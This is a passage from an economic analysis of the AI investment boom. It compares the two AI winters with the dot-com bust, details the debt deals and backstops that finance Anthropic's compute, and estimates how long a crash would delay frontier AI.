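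Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf checked whether busy quarters are simply times when better or riskier ideas are available. They looked at changes in venture funding that followed earlier fund-raising by buyout funds, which invest in established companies. Pension funds and universities often set their contributions to buyout and venture funds together, so this money has little to do with new ideas for start-ups. The result held, which suggests that plentiful money itself leads investors to take more risks.

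Google got its first venture funding in 1999, near the top of the boom, when other companies already dominated web search. The venture capital firm Sequoia invested $12.5 million, and its stake was worth $4 billion by 2005. In a weaker market, Sequoia might have chosen a safer investment.

These studies suggest that a crash would mostly hurt frontier AI companies that don't exist yet or have just started. OpenAI and Anthropic are more like the late-stage companies, which recessions hardly affected. But that is only partly reassuring, because none of the late-stage companies in the data needed tens of billions of dollars a year.

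### Inventors in the Great Depression

The dot-com bust caused only a mild recession. Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti (2022), in *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation*, studied a much deeper crisis, the Great Depression. In the 1920s, about 70% of American patents came from independent inventors, who worked outside companies and often relied on local investors. Babina and colleagues used bank closures to measure how severely the Depression hit each county, then compared harder-hit counties with others in the same state.

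Independent inventors' patents fell by 13% more in the harder-hit areas, and the gap lasted for 70 years. The fall was largest among young and inexperienced inventors. But large companies in those areas filed more patents than before, partly because the same kinds of inventors went to work for them. The lost patents were mostly of lower quality, and an earlier version of the study, *Crisis Innovation*, found no fall in later citations.

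The evidence that the crisis moved invention into large companies is therefore clearer than the evidence that it reduced invention. The method only compares counties with each other, so it can't measure the total effect on the country. If every county had lost the same number of inventions, the comparison would have missed the loss.

### The first AI winter

AI has had its own funding collapses, and they are a much less reassuring precedent. In 1972 the British Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to review the field. His report, published in 1973, concluded that AI had fallen far short of what researchers had promised. A major reason was "combinatorial explosion". If a robot has ten possible actions at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and 10 billion possible ten-step plans. Programs that could solve small puzzles therefore failed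 on realistic problems.

The council stopped supporting most British AI research, although groups at Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex continued on a smaller scale. Edinburgh lost its funding for Freddy, a robot that could assemble a toy car from a pile of parts.

In the United States, most of the money for AI research came from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. In 1969 Congress restricted military research to projects with a direct military use, and DARPA became less willing to pay for open-ended work. It spent about $3 million a year for five years on speech recognition. In 1976 Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, met the programme's target by recognising about 1,000 words with few errors. DARPA still declined to fund a second phase and did not return to large-scale speech research until the mid-1980s.

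Neural networks, the kind of system behind today's frontier models, had lost support even earlier. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest networks couldn't learn some basic patterns. Paul Werbos described a way to train more complex networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but few researchers took it up until David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised it in 1986. The method, which all frontier labs now use, was therefore delayed by up to twelve years.

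Other research continued because it had other funders. The National Institutes of Health supported Stanford's work on MYCIN, a program that recommended treatments for blood infections by applying several hundred rules collected from doctors. These programs, called expert systems, led the recovery. In 1980 the computer maker DEC began using one called XCON to choose the parts for each customer's order, and by the mid-1980s it was saving the company tens of millions of dollars a year.

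Governments resumed funding AI soon afterwards. Japan began its Fifth Generation computer project in 1982. Britain started the £350 million Alvey programme in 1983, ten years after Lighthill's report, and DARPA began a ten-year computing programme with a planned budget of about $1 billion.

### The second AI winter

Expert systems created a market for Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI at the time. That market collapsed in 1987 because ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun could run the same software more cheaply. LMI, one of the main manufacturers, went bankrupt that year, and its rival Symbolics shrank and eventually failed.

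Customers had also found expert systems hard to maintain. About half of XCON's rules needed changing every year as DEC's products changed. Companies kept the systems that worked, but they had less reason to buy new ones.

That same year Jack Schwartz took charge of DARPA's computing office. He thought expert systems were clever programming with little potential for further progress, and he cut their funding sharply. Japan ended the Fifth Generation project in 1992 without reaching its most ambitious goals.

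Again, the cuts didn't affect all research. DARPA started a neural network programme in the late 1980s, even as it cut funding for expert systems. At AT&T's Bell Labs, Yann LeCun and colleagues built neural networks that could read handwriting, and by the late 1990s banks were using them to read more than a tenth of American cheques. IBM funded statistical speech recognition and Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. That same year, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM, a type of neural network that most leading language systems later used.

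Recovery took much longer this time. Large companies began to invest heavily in AI only after 2012, when Hinton and two of his students won an image-recognition contest with a neural network. That was 25 years after the Lisp machine market collapsed.

### Did the winters slow AI, or did slow AI cause the winters?

Lighthill and Schwartz cut funding because they thought the research had stalled, and they were partly right. The methods of the 1970s couldn't handle combinatorial explosion, and expert systems didn't learn from experience. Progress would probably have slowed somewhat even with full funding.

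Computers were also too weak for neural networks to show what they could do. Hinton's students trained their 2012 network on two graphics cards made for video games, which were many thousands of times faster than a computer a university could have afforded in 1987. More money in 1990 would have bought more computers, but not nearly enough to make up that difference.

Epoch AI's data support this. Its 2022 study of notable AI systems found that training compute doubled about every 20 months from the 1950s until 2010, without an obvious break during either winter. The study includes few systems from the early decades, so a pause of several years might not show. But the steady growth makes sense, because compute grew about as fast as chips improved and hardly depended on larger budgets. Training compute now grows more than three times as fast as chips improve, and the extra growth comes from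 spending that another winter could stop.

The cuts probably did the most harm to cheap research that depended on people. In the 1970s, for example, a few more researchers could have explored Werbos's training method on the computers of the time. Students also chose other subjects, and some researchers stopped using the term "artificial intelligence" in their grant applications.

### Why the internet recovered and AI didn't

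| | Internet after 2000 | AI after 1973 | AI after 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying users | Hundreds of millions | Almost none | Hundreds of companies |
| Leftover assets | Fibre that newcomers could use | Little equipment, some trained researchers | Lisp machines, which soon became obsolete |
| Main sources of money | Subscribers, advertisers, shareholders and lenders | A few government agencies | DARPA, Japan's government and corporate customers |
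| Recovery | Use never fell, venture funding took 18 years | 7 to 10 years | About 25 years |

The internet had paying users, which explains a good part of the difference. When an internet provider went bankrupt, another company had a reason to take over its customers. But there was nobody to sell the speech recognition system Harpy to when DARPA stopped paying for such work in 1976.

But AI also had paying users in 1987, and they didn't prevent the second winter. Their money supported the systems they already had and did little for research on new ones. Broadband was different because customers wanted more of it every year and paid for the networks that provided it. So revenue protects a technology best when customers keep paying for improvements. Frontier labs meet that condition so far, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026.

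Cheap assets left over from the booms mattered less than people often think. The fibre glut lowered costs for YouTube and Google, but local networks made up most of the cost of getting online, and companies had to build those after the crash. AI's recovery after 2012 also relied on cheap hardware, but that hardware came from the video game industry, not from an earlier AI boom.

The fibre glut's larger benefit was that internet traffic could grow for years without much new investment. AI developers have no similar spare capacity, because they already use nearly all the advanced chips that factories can make. After a crash they could take over other users' chips, but AI chips go out of date much sooner than fibre cables.

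The evidence best fits the explanation that AI research was vulnerable because it depended on a few funders. A single report was enough to stop most AI research in Britain, and a policy change at DARPA did similar damage in the United States. The projects that survived usually had other funders, such as the National Institutes of Health, Bell Labs or IBM. The internet had millions of subscribers and many competing companies, so no single decision could stop it.

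A rival explanation is that the internet worked and early AI didn't. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) distinguishes busts in which a technology falls short of expectations from busts in which it brings real gains that investors can't turn into enough profit. The dot-com crash was mostly of the second kind, and both AI winters were mostly of the first. Three cases are too few to separate this explanation from the effect of having few funders, because a technology that works also attracts more customers and investors.

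Today's AI clearly works well enough to attract customers, so a crash would probably look more like 2000 than 1973. But four companies, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, account for most of the planned spending on AI data centres. If two of them cut their plans at the same time, no other group of investors could easily replace them.

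## How is the AI boom financed, and where could the financing break?

The hyperscalers together still earn enough to pay for their own data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic don't, so they rely on loans, suppliers' guarantees and share sales. Investors back them because they expect the labs' revenue to keep growing. Lenders will probably keep financing new compute through 2027. The most likely cause of a break in financing is an industry-wide fall in demand, because the companies that guarantee the loans would lose sales at the same time.

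### From cash flow to share sales

The most secure source of money is the cash that hyperscalers earn from advertising, online shopping, software and cloud services, because no outsider has to approve its use. Even after the recent fall in their free cash flow, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together could have paid for everything they built in the year to September 2026 without borrowing.

Hyperscalers also finance AI with bonds, which are backed by the whole company and require interest payments whether or not AI makes money. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is more than twice the 2025 amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. By June, Google had announced plans to raise $80 billion for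 its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

Loans to special purpose vehicles (SPVs) are riskier. An SPV is a company that exists for a single deal. It borrows money, buys chips or a building, and leases them to a user. Its lenders can usually claim only the lease payments and the equipment.

The least reliable source of funding is the sale of shares in the labs. Labs never have to repay this money, but investors are not obliged to buy, and a crash could stop new sales within days. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, beating SpaceX's June record of $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has postponed its listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue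 soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

The Bank of England's December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years. The Bank expected outside investors, mostly lenders, to supply about half.

### How Anthropic got a gigawatt of chips on credit

Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. By August 2026, Epoch AI had traced nearly $50 billion of debt funding the plan. Other companies had borrowed most of it on the basis of Anthropic's promise to pay rent.

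The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google develops with the chipmaker Broadcom. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending. An SPV buys racks of TPUs that draw more than a gigawatt in total and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lenders provide the money in about 16 instalments as the racks arrive, so the debt never far exceeds the value of the equipment they could seize.

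| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

Broadcom's promise is a vendor backstop, in which a supplier agrees to cover part of the lenders' losses if its customer stops paying. In return, Broadcom sells more chips. It pays nothing upfront, and its liability is reportedly capped at $29 billion.

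The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. Epoch AI treats this gap as the most that the backstop could be worth, because the A2 lenders also get their money back sooner. If Anthropic repaid the $24 billion in equal annual payments over five years, it would pay about $5.7 billion a year at 5.75% and $6.1 billion at 8.5%, or 8% more. If all of Anthropic's compute became 8% more expensive, the setback would be about two weeks, according to the delay formula. A refusal to lend would be far worse, because someone would have to find the whole $34.5 billion in advance.

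Five project companies have borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the data centres and supply the capacity to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google covers part of the lenders' losses. At Lake Mariner, a site owned by the developer TeraWulf, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or pay a lump sum towards the debt. In exchange for this backing, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

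The $3.2 billion loan for Lake Mariner still carries 7.75% interest. Epoch AI thinks the rate reflects possible construction delays and the limits on Google's support. Fluidstack starts paying rent on each building only when it is ready, so a delay could cause losses even while demand for AI is strong.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Investors arranged much of the debt for this compute before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026, and they lent $4.5 billion without a backstop.

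### Can the backstops grow with the boom?

A larger deal has since supported that conclusion. On 26 October 2026, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone announced $63 billion to buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment for Anthropic. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* puts the senior debt at about $43.5 billion, and Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) reports that Broadcom backstops an equal amount. The share of the money without a backstop therefore rose from 13% in the earlier deal to 31% in this one. Investors seem more willing to rely on Anthropic itself, though they may be charging more to do so.

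Broadcom has also agreed to lend directly to Anthropic, providing up to $42 billion towards a five-year chip lease worth $125.2 billion, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Anthropic gives Broadcom notes in place of part of the rent, rather than receiving cash, and that the 9% annual interest is added to the debt every quarter. At that rate, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years.

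These three promises total up to $114.5 billion, though some may overlap. Broadcom expects about the same amount in AI chip revenue in its 2027 financial year, when Anthropic should be its largest compute customer. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would lose that customer and owe money to the lenders at the same time.

Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to go much further and finance more than 20 gigawatts for frontier labs through 2028. At the first deal's price per gigawatt, this would take about $690 billion of debt. If Broadcom backed the same share as in either deal so far, it would have to guarantee $480–580 billion, at least twice the AI revenue it expects in its 2028 financial year. Its liability at any one time would be lower, because labs would repay the early loans while later ones were starting. But Moody's has warned that several such deals in a short time would increase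 Broadcom's risk. Other guarantors would have to help, or lenders would have to accept more debt without a backstop.

Google is a stronger guarantor than Broadcom because it has large advertising earnings and could run its own models in any data centre it had to take over. Broadcom would have to find another user for the chips.

Backstops therefore work well if one lab fails while the rest of the industry is growing, but much less well in a general slump, when the guarantors' own sales are falling. All of Epoch AI's evidence comes from a rising market, so it is a good guide to the next year or so but a poor guide to a crash.

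### What do the labs earn, lose and owe?

Anthropic published its third-quarter results on 2 November 2026 in an update to the prospectus for its share sale, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from what it told investors, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site.

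| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Compared with the previous quarter | +47% | nearly +50% |
| Compared with a year earlier | 12 times as much | almost 3 times as much |
| Adjusted operating margin, before share-based pay | +15% | −109% |

Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million after share-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations, compared with an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. The company mostly blames compute it rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under its long contracts.

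Anthropic's net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that is an accounting effect. The company has issued convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though it used no cash.

Anthropic's commitments are a more serious risk. It has promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Only $70 billion is due within twelve months, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The total excludes another $150–175 billion of expected compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

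Anthropic can easily afford the $70 billion due in the first year. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and it has since sold $81.3 billion of shares. Together, these come to more than three times the amount due, without counting any revenue from customers.

Anthropic's ability to pay for the later years depends on growth. If the other $825 billion fell due evenly over the following five years, Anthropic would owe $165 billion a year, almost two and a half times its current annualized revenue. Its revenue has so far grown much faster than it would need to. But Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. In June, customers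 had contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, roughly $1 for every $83 that Anthropic has since committed to spend.

In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and new models and $2.4 billion on running its models for customers. A lab that ran short of money could therefore save the most by cutting research, which would slow progress but might keep the company in business. Long contracts limit these savings, because Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the compute.

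OpenAI depends more on its investors. In the third quarter it lost $10.9 billion before share-based pay, which cost another $2.6 billion. Its loss per dollar of revenue fell to $1.09 from $1.50 in the previous quarter, but a year at the third-quarter rate would still mean a loss of about $44 billion before share-based pay. Some of that isn't cash, so OpenAI may need to raise less.

Investors have also had reason to doubt OpenAI's figures. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) says that in October the company reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. The lower figure fits better with a quarter in which its revenue was $10 billion.

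### Why economists expect a fall in share prices

Five economists at the European Central Bank argued in August 2026 that share prices will probably fall even if investors are behaving rationally (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026, *The AI boom*). They note that American shares are close to their highest price ever relative to companies' average earnings over the past ten years. The article does not represent the bank's views.

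They argue that uncertainty about how much a new technology will earn makes its shares valuable, because a shareholder can lose only the purchase price but could gain many times that. At first, a failure would hurt only a few companies, and investors can protect themselves by owning many different shares. Once the whole economy uses the technology, a failure would hurt almost every company at once. Investors then demand a higher return for the risk, so they pay less for the shares.

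A simple formula shows the size of the effect. If a company's profits grow at a rate g and investors demand a return of r, its shares are worth:

price = yearly profit / (r − g)

With g = 4% and r = 7%, a dollar of yearly profit is worth about $33. If investors start to demand a 9% return, it is worth $20. Even if the new technology raised profits by a quarter, the shares would be worth only $25, which is 25% less than before.

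Andersson and colleagues add a more familiar explanation: overconfident investors pay too much, and prices fall further when they realize it. They think the railway, electricity and internet booms fit this pattern. But their forecast is hard to test, because they also say that nobody can know the timing and that prices might first rise so far that they stay above today's level even after the fall.

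Households in the euro area hold about €440 billion in American technology shares, mostly through funds, and many may not realise how much of their money depends on a few companies. If share prices fell and these households withdrew their money, the funds would have to sell shares, which would push prices down further. Governments and central banks also have less room to limit the damage than they had in 2000.

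The Bank of England worries more about the debt. Its November 2026 report warned that AI loans were becoming more complex, circular and opaque, which made trouble in one place more likely to spread, according to 信報財經新聞's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026). Broadcom's arrangement with Anthropic is circular because Broadcom lends money to a customer that uses it to rent Broadcom's chips. A partner at the bank Rothschild & Co, quoted by KSL, called the industry's financing "quite a concentrated bet right now on two companies".

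### The reply: customers are paying and capacity is full

The usual defence of the boom is that it has real customers. Anthropic is growing more slowly than before, but at 47% a quarter it would still more than quadruple in a year, about as fast as its spending on compute is growing. In *The AI boom and its risks*, Weidensteiner and Balz (2026) see a growing danger of a bubble, but in July they expected the boom to continue for the time being.

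There is also little sign of idle capacity, whereas most of the new fibre carried no traffic after the dot-com crash. Anthropic pays extra for compute at short notice, which it would not have to do if data centres stood empty. It is building up its own dedicated capacity partly to replace these expensive contracts.

The chip shortage is good evidence that the industry hasn't overbuilt yet, but weaker evidence about what would happen if investors lost confidence, because their money pays for part of the demand. OpenAI spends more than twice what it earns, and most of Anthropic's compute in early 2026 went to research that doesn't bring in revenue until later. If both labs had to cover their spending from sales, they would use fewer chips, and the shortage could end quickly.

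Full data centres don't guarantee profits, either. OpenAI has cut its prices sharply to win customers. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. That is small compared with $17 billion, but a longer price war could leave the labs unable to pay their data-centre rent even if they have plenty of users.

### What could start a crisis?

Several events could set one off, and some have already happened on a small scale:

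- **Revenue falls short of plans.** Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, according to Rijo. Anthropic could therefore lose investment at the same time as sales.
- **Borrowing becomes more expensive everywhere.** The Bank of England says global borrowing costs have already risen. The hyperscalers could cope, but a developer that earns only a little more than its interest payments might not.
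- **Data centres open late.** Their developers would owe interest before they received any rent.
- **A much better chip appears.** Older chips would lose value, and lenders would have less to seize if a borrower failed.
- **A large share sale fails.** OpenAI is more vulnerable to this than Anthropic, which has just raised enough for several years of losses at its present rate.
- **A government stops a lab from selling its best models.** The American order of June 2026 interrupted access to Anthropic's for less than three weeks. A ban of a year would cut off revenue while the rent still had to be paid.

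A general fall in demand would be the most dangerous, because it would reduce the labs' revenue, the resale value of chips and the guarantors' sales at the same time.

### One default, step by step

Suppose that Anthropic stops paying for the Google chips when the SPV owes the full $34.5 billion. Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. The A1 and A2 lenders get the proceeds up to $30 billion, then Broadcom covers what they are still missing, up to $29 billion. The B lenders get only what is left of the proceeds. Ignoring interest and legal costs, the losses depend on what the racks sell for:

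| Racks sell for | B lenders lose | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $31 billion | $3.5 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $21 billion | $4.5 billion | $9 billion | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $4.5 billion | $20 billion | Nothing |
| Nothing | $4.5 billion | $29 billion | $1 billion |

If Anthropic alone were in trouble, other companies would want the chips. But each year's new chips give about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar as the previous year's, so a year-old rack would probably fetch around two-thirds of its original price. That is close to the $21 billion case, which Broadcom could afford. In an industry-wide slump, most potential buyers would be cutting their own spending, so the price could be much lower.

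The data centres would be affected next, because Fluidstack might not be able to pay rent to the five project companies without Anthropic's payments. Google would then have to step in, or the lenders would take over the buildings.

Broadcom's separate $125.2 billion lease could make matters worse. Anthropic has warned investors that some defaults would make a large part of its lease payments due at once while restricting its use of the $42 billion loan. Any new notes would carry 13% interest instead of 9%.

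The cloud companies would also suffer. As of October, Anthropic had promised to pay at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceX's AI division and Microsoft. These companies have planned data centres around those payments and would have to find other customers, use the compute themselves or build less. Broadcom would probably order fewer chips from TSMC.

One failure could then spread to companies that were still paying their bills, because lenders would reassess them too. A bank that had just lost money on Anthropic's chips would charge OpenAI more interest or refuse to lend to it, and a smaller cloud company might be unable to refinance its loans even if its data centres were full.

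A rescue is more likely than this whole sequence. Google and Amazon own part of Anthropic and sell it compute, so they would lose both an investment and a customer if it collapsed. They would therefore have good reason to let it pay later or to put in more money, though they would be less able to do so if OpenAI needed help in the same month.

### How investment responded to past shocks

The first large fall came in January 2025. On 20 January DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best at a much lower price, and investors began to fear that AI would need fewer chips. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss of any company until then.

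The buyers of those chips hardly reacted. Within two weeks Meta had confirmed plans to spend $60–65 billion in 2025 and Microsoft had kept to $80 billion for its financial year. Alphabet announced $75 billion and Amazon about $100 billion, both well above their 2024 spending. Several executives argued that cheaper AI would lead people to use more of it. Nvidia's share price had recovered by June, despite a second fall in April over tariffs.

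Investment also held up after the trillion-dollar loss of 30 October 2026, and Amazon and Google still planned to spend more in 2027. Less than three weeks after the loss, Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above its expected range, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Investors had perhaps become more cautious, since Reuters had reported in early October that the company might be worth $2 trillion, but they still bought more shares than in any earlier listing.

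These cases show that a sudden fall in share prices doesn't stop construction when companies have cash and lenders keep lending. In each case the hyperscalers' other businesses kept making money, and bond investors kept buying. After 2000, by contrast, telecoms companies struggled to borrow for years.

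## How much would an AI crash slow the frontier

A fall in AI share prices alone would probably delay frontier AI by no more than six weeks. Two years of flat spending would delay it by roughly 7 to 18 months, and a deep cut that bankrupted some labs would delay it by about 15 to 32 months. Developers have probably already ordered most of the compute they will use in 2027, so a crash that began now would mostly affect models from 2028 onwards.

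### From a modest delay to a complete stall

In 2024 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warned that AI shares could crash. Based on option prices, he put the chance of Nvidia's shares halving within a year at about 15%. He expected a crash to delay AI progress, for example because start-ups without revenue would run out of money, but only modestly. If AI shares halved, he thought he might push back his forecast of transformative AI by a couple of years.

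A reader replied that a crash would hurt AI more than it had hurt the internet. The reader argued that AI progress comes from exponential improvements in compute and algorithms, which depend on exponential growth in investment and in the number of researchers, and that a crash would stop that growth. The reader contrasted this with the iPhone, whose development nervous investors could hardly have slowed, because in 2017 Apple had more than $250 billion in cash and no good way to invest it.

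Todd agreed that AI progress would slow a lot if investment in compute fell and stayed low. But he said shares can crash without investment falling much, because the hyperscalers' other businesses bring in steady revenue. He found this less reassuring than he had in 2024, since companies now borrow more of the money they invest. He also argued that past spending has already determined much of the coming growth in compute. A cut made today might take a couple of years to have an effect, and new advances might have revived investment by then. This persuaded the reader that lower investment and weaker models were less likely to reinforce each other in a downward spiral.

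Events in 2022 support Todd's first point. Nvidia's shares fell by about 60% at one stage, and Meta's lost 64% over the year. OpenAI still trained GPT-4 and released ChatGPT that year, and Meta raised its capex from $19 billion to $32 billion. Meta's shareholders did have some influence, but the company didn't cut capex until 2023, and then only by about an eighth, to $28 billion.

According to one estimate from an online discussion in late 2025, the largest models of 2031 could use 200 to 400 times as much training compute as the best models of late 2025, but a burst bubble might reduce this to about a third. The length of the delay would depend on how fast compute was growing at the time. At the present 5.2× a year, a lab would make up a factor of three in eight months. But in the same projection, growth slows to little more than the rate at which chips improve. At 1.49× a year, making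 up the same loss would take two years and nine months.

The most extreme version is a fictional scenario, *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* (Yitz, 2025), in which a trade war turns into a second Great Depression and ends in a new AI winter. Yitz published it four days after Trump announced his tariffs in April 2025, as an alternative to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. Yitz did not consider it the most likely future.

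The financial crash in *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* does surprisingly little to slow frontier AI. Most AI companies close or nearly close in 2025, but the leading one quadruples its compute that year. By early 2027, AI is slightly better than humans at most tasks they can do on a computer. Progress stalls only after China invades Taiwan and TSMC's engineers destroy their own factory, which would take more than four years to replace. The story therefore illustrates a supply cut-off better than it does a financial crash.

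### What are old chips worth after a crash?

Many people who expect a short delay argue that a crash would leave behind a lot of cheap compute. By Epoch AI's figures, a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. The owner needs about $8.5 billion a year in rent, before interest, to recover the whole cost over five years. Someone who bought the site for almost nothing in a bankruptcy would make money at any rent above $0.9 billion a year. Rents could therefore fall by almost 90% before anyone had a reason to switch the chips off.

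Lower compute rents would help a lab that was short of money. If its budget and rents both halved, it could use as much compute as before. But frontier labs are used to having several times as much compute every year, and lower rents wouldn't increase the supply of chips. If compute normally grows 2.5× a year, the chips installed at the time of a crash would provide only 16% of the compute planned for two years later.

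Chips also lose their value much faster than fibre did. Better equipment kept raising the capacity of old cables, but the owner of an AI chip can only improve its software. With price-performance growing 1.49× a year, a chip should be worth about 67% of its original price after one year, 45% after two and 30% after three, even in a healthy market.

By the same figures, old chips would stay useful for about five and a half years unless faults stopped them first, because a new data centre couldn't undercut the running costs of an old one until then. Hyperscalers usually write off their servers over a similar period, five to six years.

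Cheap compute might help small research groups more than the frontier labs. Some researchers would also face less pressure to release products, which would give them time to try designs that large companies had ignored. If one of these designs needed much less compute, the crash might speed up progress in the long run, though this is too uncertain to plan on.

A lab that survived a crash by cutting research would still slow the frontier. One argument that labs would survive is that they can make such cuts at short notice, while cloud companies are left with buildings that take years to pay for themselves.

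### Who would take over a failed lab?

Larger companies have already absorbed several AI developers that struggled to pay for their own models. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection and paid about $650 million to license its technology. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI that August, for about $2.7 billion. Elon Musk's AI company is now part of SpaceX.

Researchers can change employers quickly. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened within days to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned, so the move never happened, but the episode suggests a lab's staff could stay together even if the company failed.

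Buying a whole lab would be harder. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it listed. Even after an 80% fall, it would cost $300 billion, almost five times the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft over the past year. A buyer would probably pay with its own shares, or take on the lab's staff and chips but not its debts.

A merger could give the surviving lab a lot more compute. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together were using 75% more than DeepMind alone, equal to about four months of normal growth. The merged lab would get this gain only once, and it might use some of it to save money because it would have fewer competitors.

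The frontier also depends less on any one lab than it seemed to in mid-2026. Tadepalli (2026) admits in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that he had counted DeepMind out, but its new Gemini models are now roughly level with OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models. If one leading lab failed, others could probably reach the same capabilities within months.

A crash would reduce the supply of researchers more if labs stopped hiring. Whitfill and colleagues base their forecasts on compute alone, but an appendix to their paper models algorithmic progress as depending on human researchers too. If the number of researchers keeps growing while compute growth slows, algorithmic progress slows less. If hiring slows as much as compute does, the result is the same as in the original model. Experienced researchers would probably find work at the surviving companies, as inventors did in the Great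 Depression. Students and new graduates are the most likely to leave the field, and labs would notice their absence only years later.

### Would governments step in?

The US government said in 2025 that an AI crash wouldn't slow the frontier. That November, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee loans for AI chips. She soon withdrew the remark, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that the country had at least five major frontier developers, so others would replace any that failed.

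That reasoning holds when one company fails, but not in an industry-wide slump. American governments have also rescued large companies before. The rescue of General Motors and Chrysler, which began in 2008, cost about $80 billion, and in August 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10% in Intel. *When it all comes crashing down* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) points out that a crash would put pressure on politicians to step in because it would hurt ordinary shareholders as well as banks and venture funds. Fear of falling behind China would add to that pressure.

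The government also has ways to support AI without calling it a rescue. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an Energy Department plan for nine supercomputers that the government and technology companies would jointly fund. The largest, Solstice, will have 100,000 Nvidia chips. If these are Blackwell chips, it will have about an eighth of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

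If the four largest hyperscalers cut their 2026 capex by a quarter, the government would need about $180 billion a year to replace the lost investment, more than twice the entire cost of the car rescue. It would have to borrow the money in a bad year. The investor Ruchir Sharma puts the US budget deficit at more than 6% of GDP already, according to a summary of his October 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay by the Chinese business site Huxiu. He expects rising interest rates on government bonds to burst the bubble, and more borrowing for a rescue could push those rates up further.

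A government would therefore probably keep a failed lab's models running, especially if the armed forces used them, and might support its research. It is much less likely to fund the yearly tripling of compute spending that the current pace of progress depends on.

### Three sizes of crash

Applying the delay formulas to these arguments gives three rough cases. All three use Epoch AI's growth rates for frontier training runs, with spending growing 3.5× a year and chips improving 1.49× a year.

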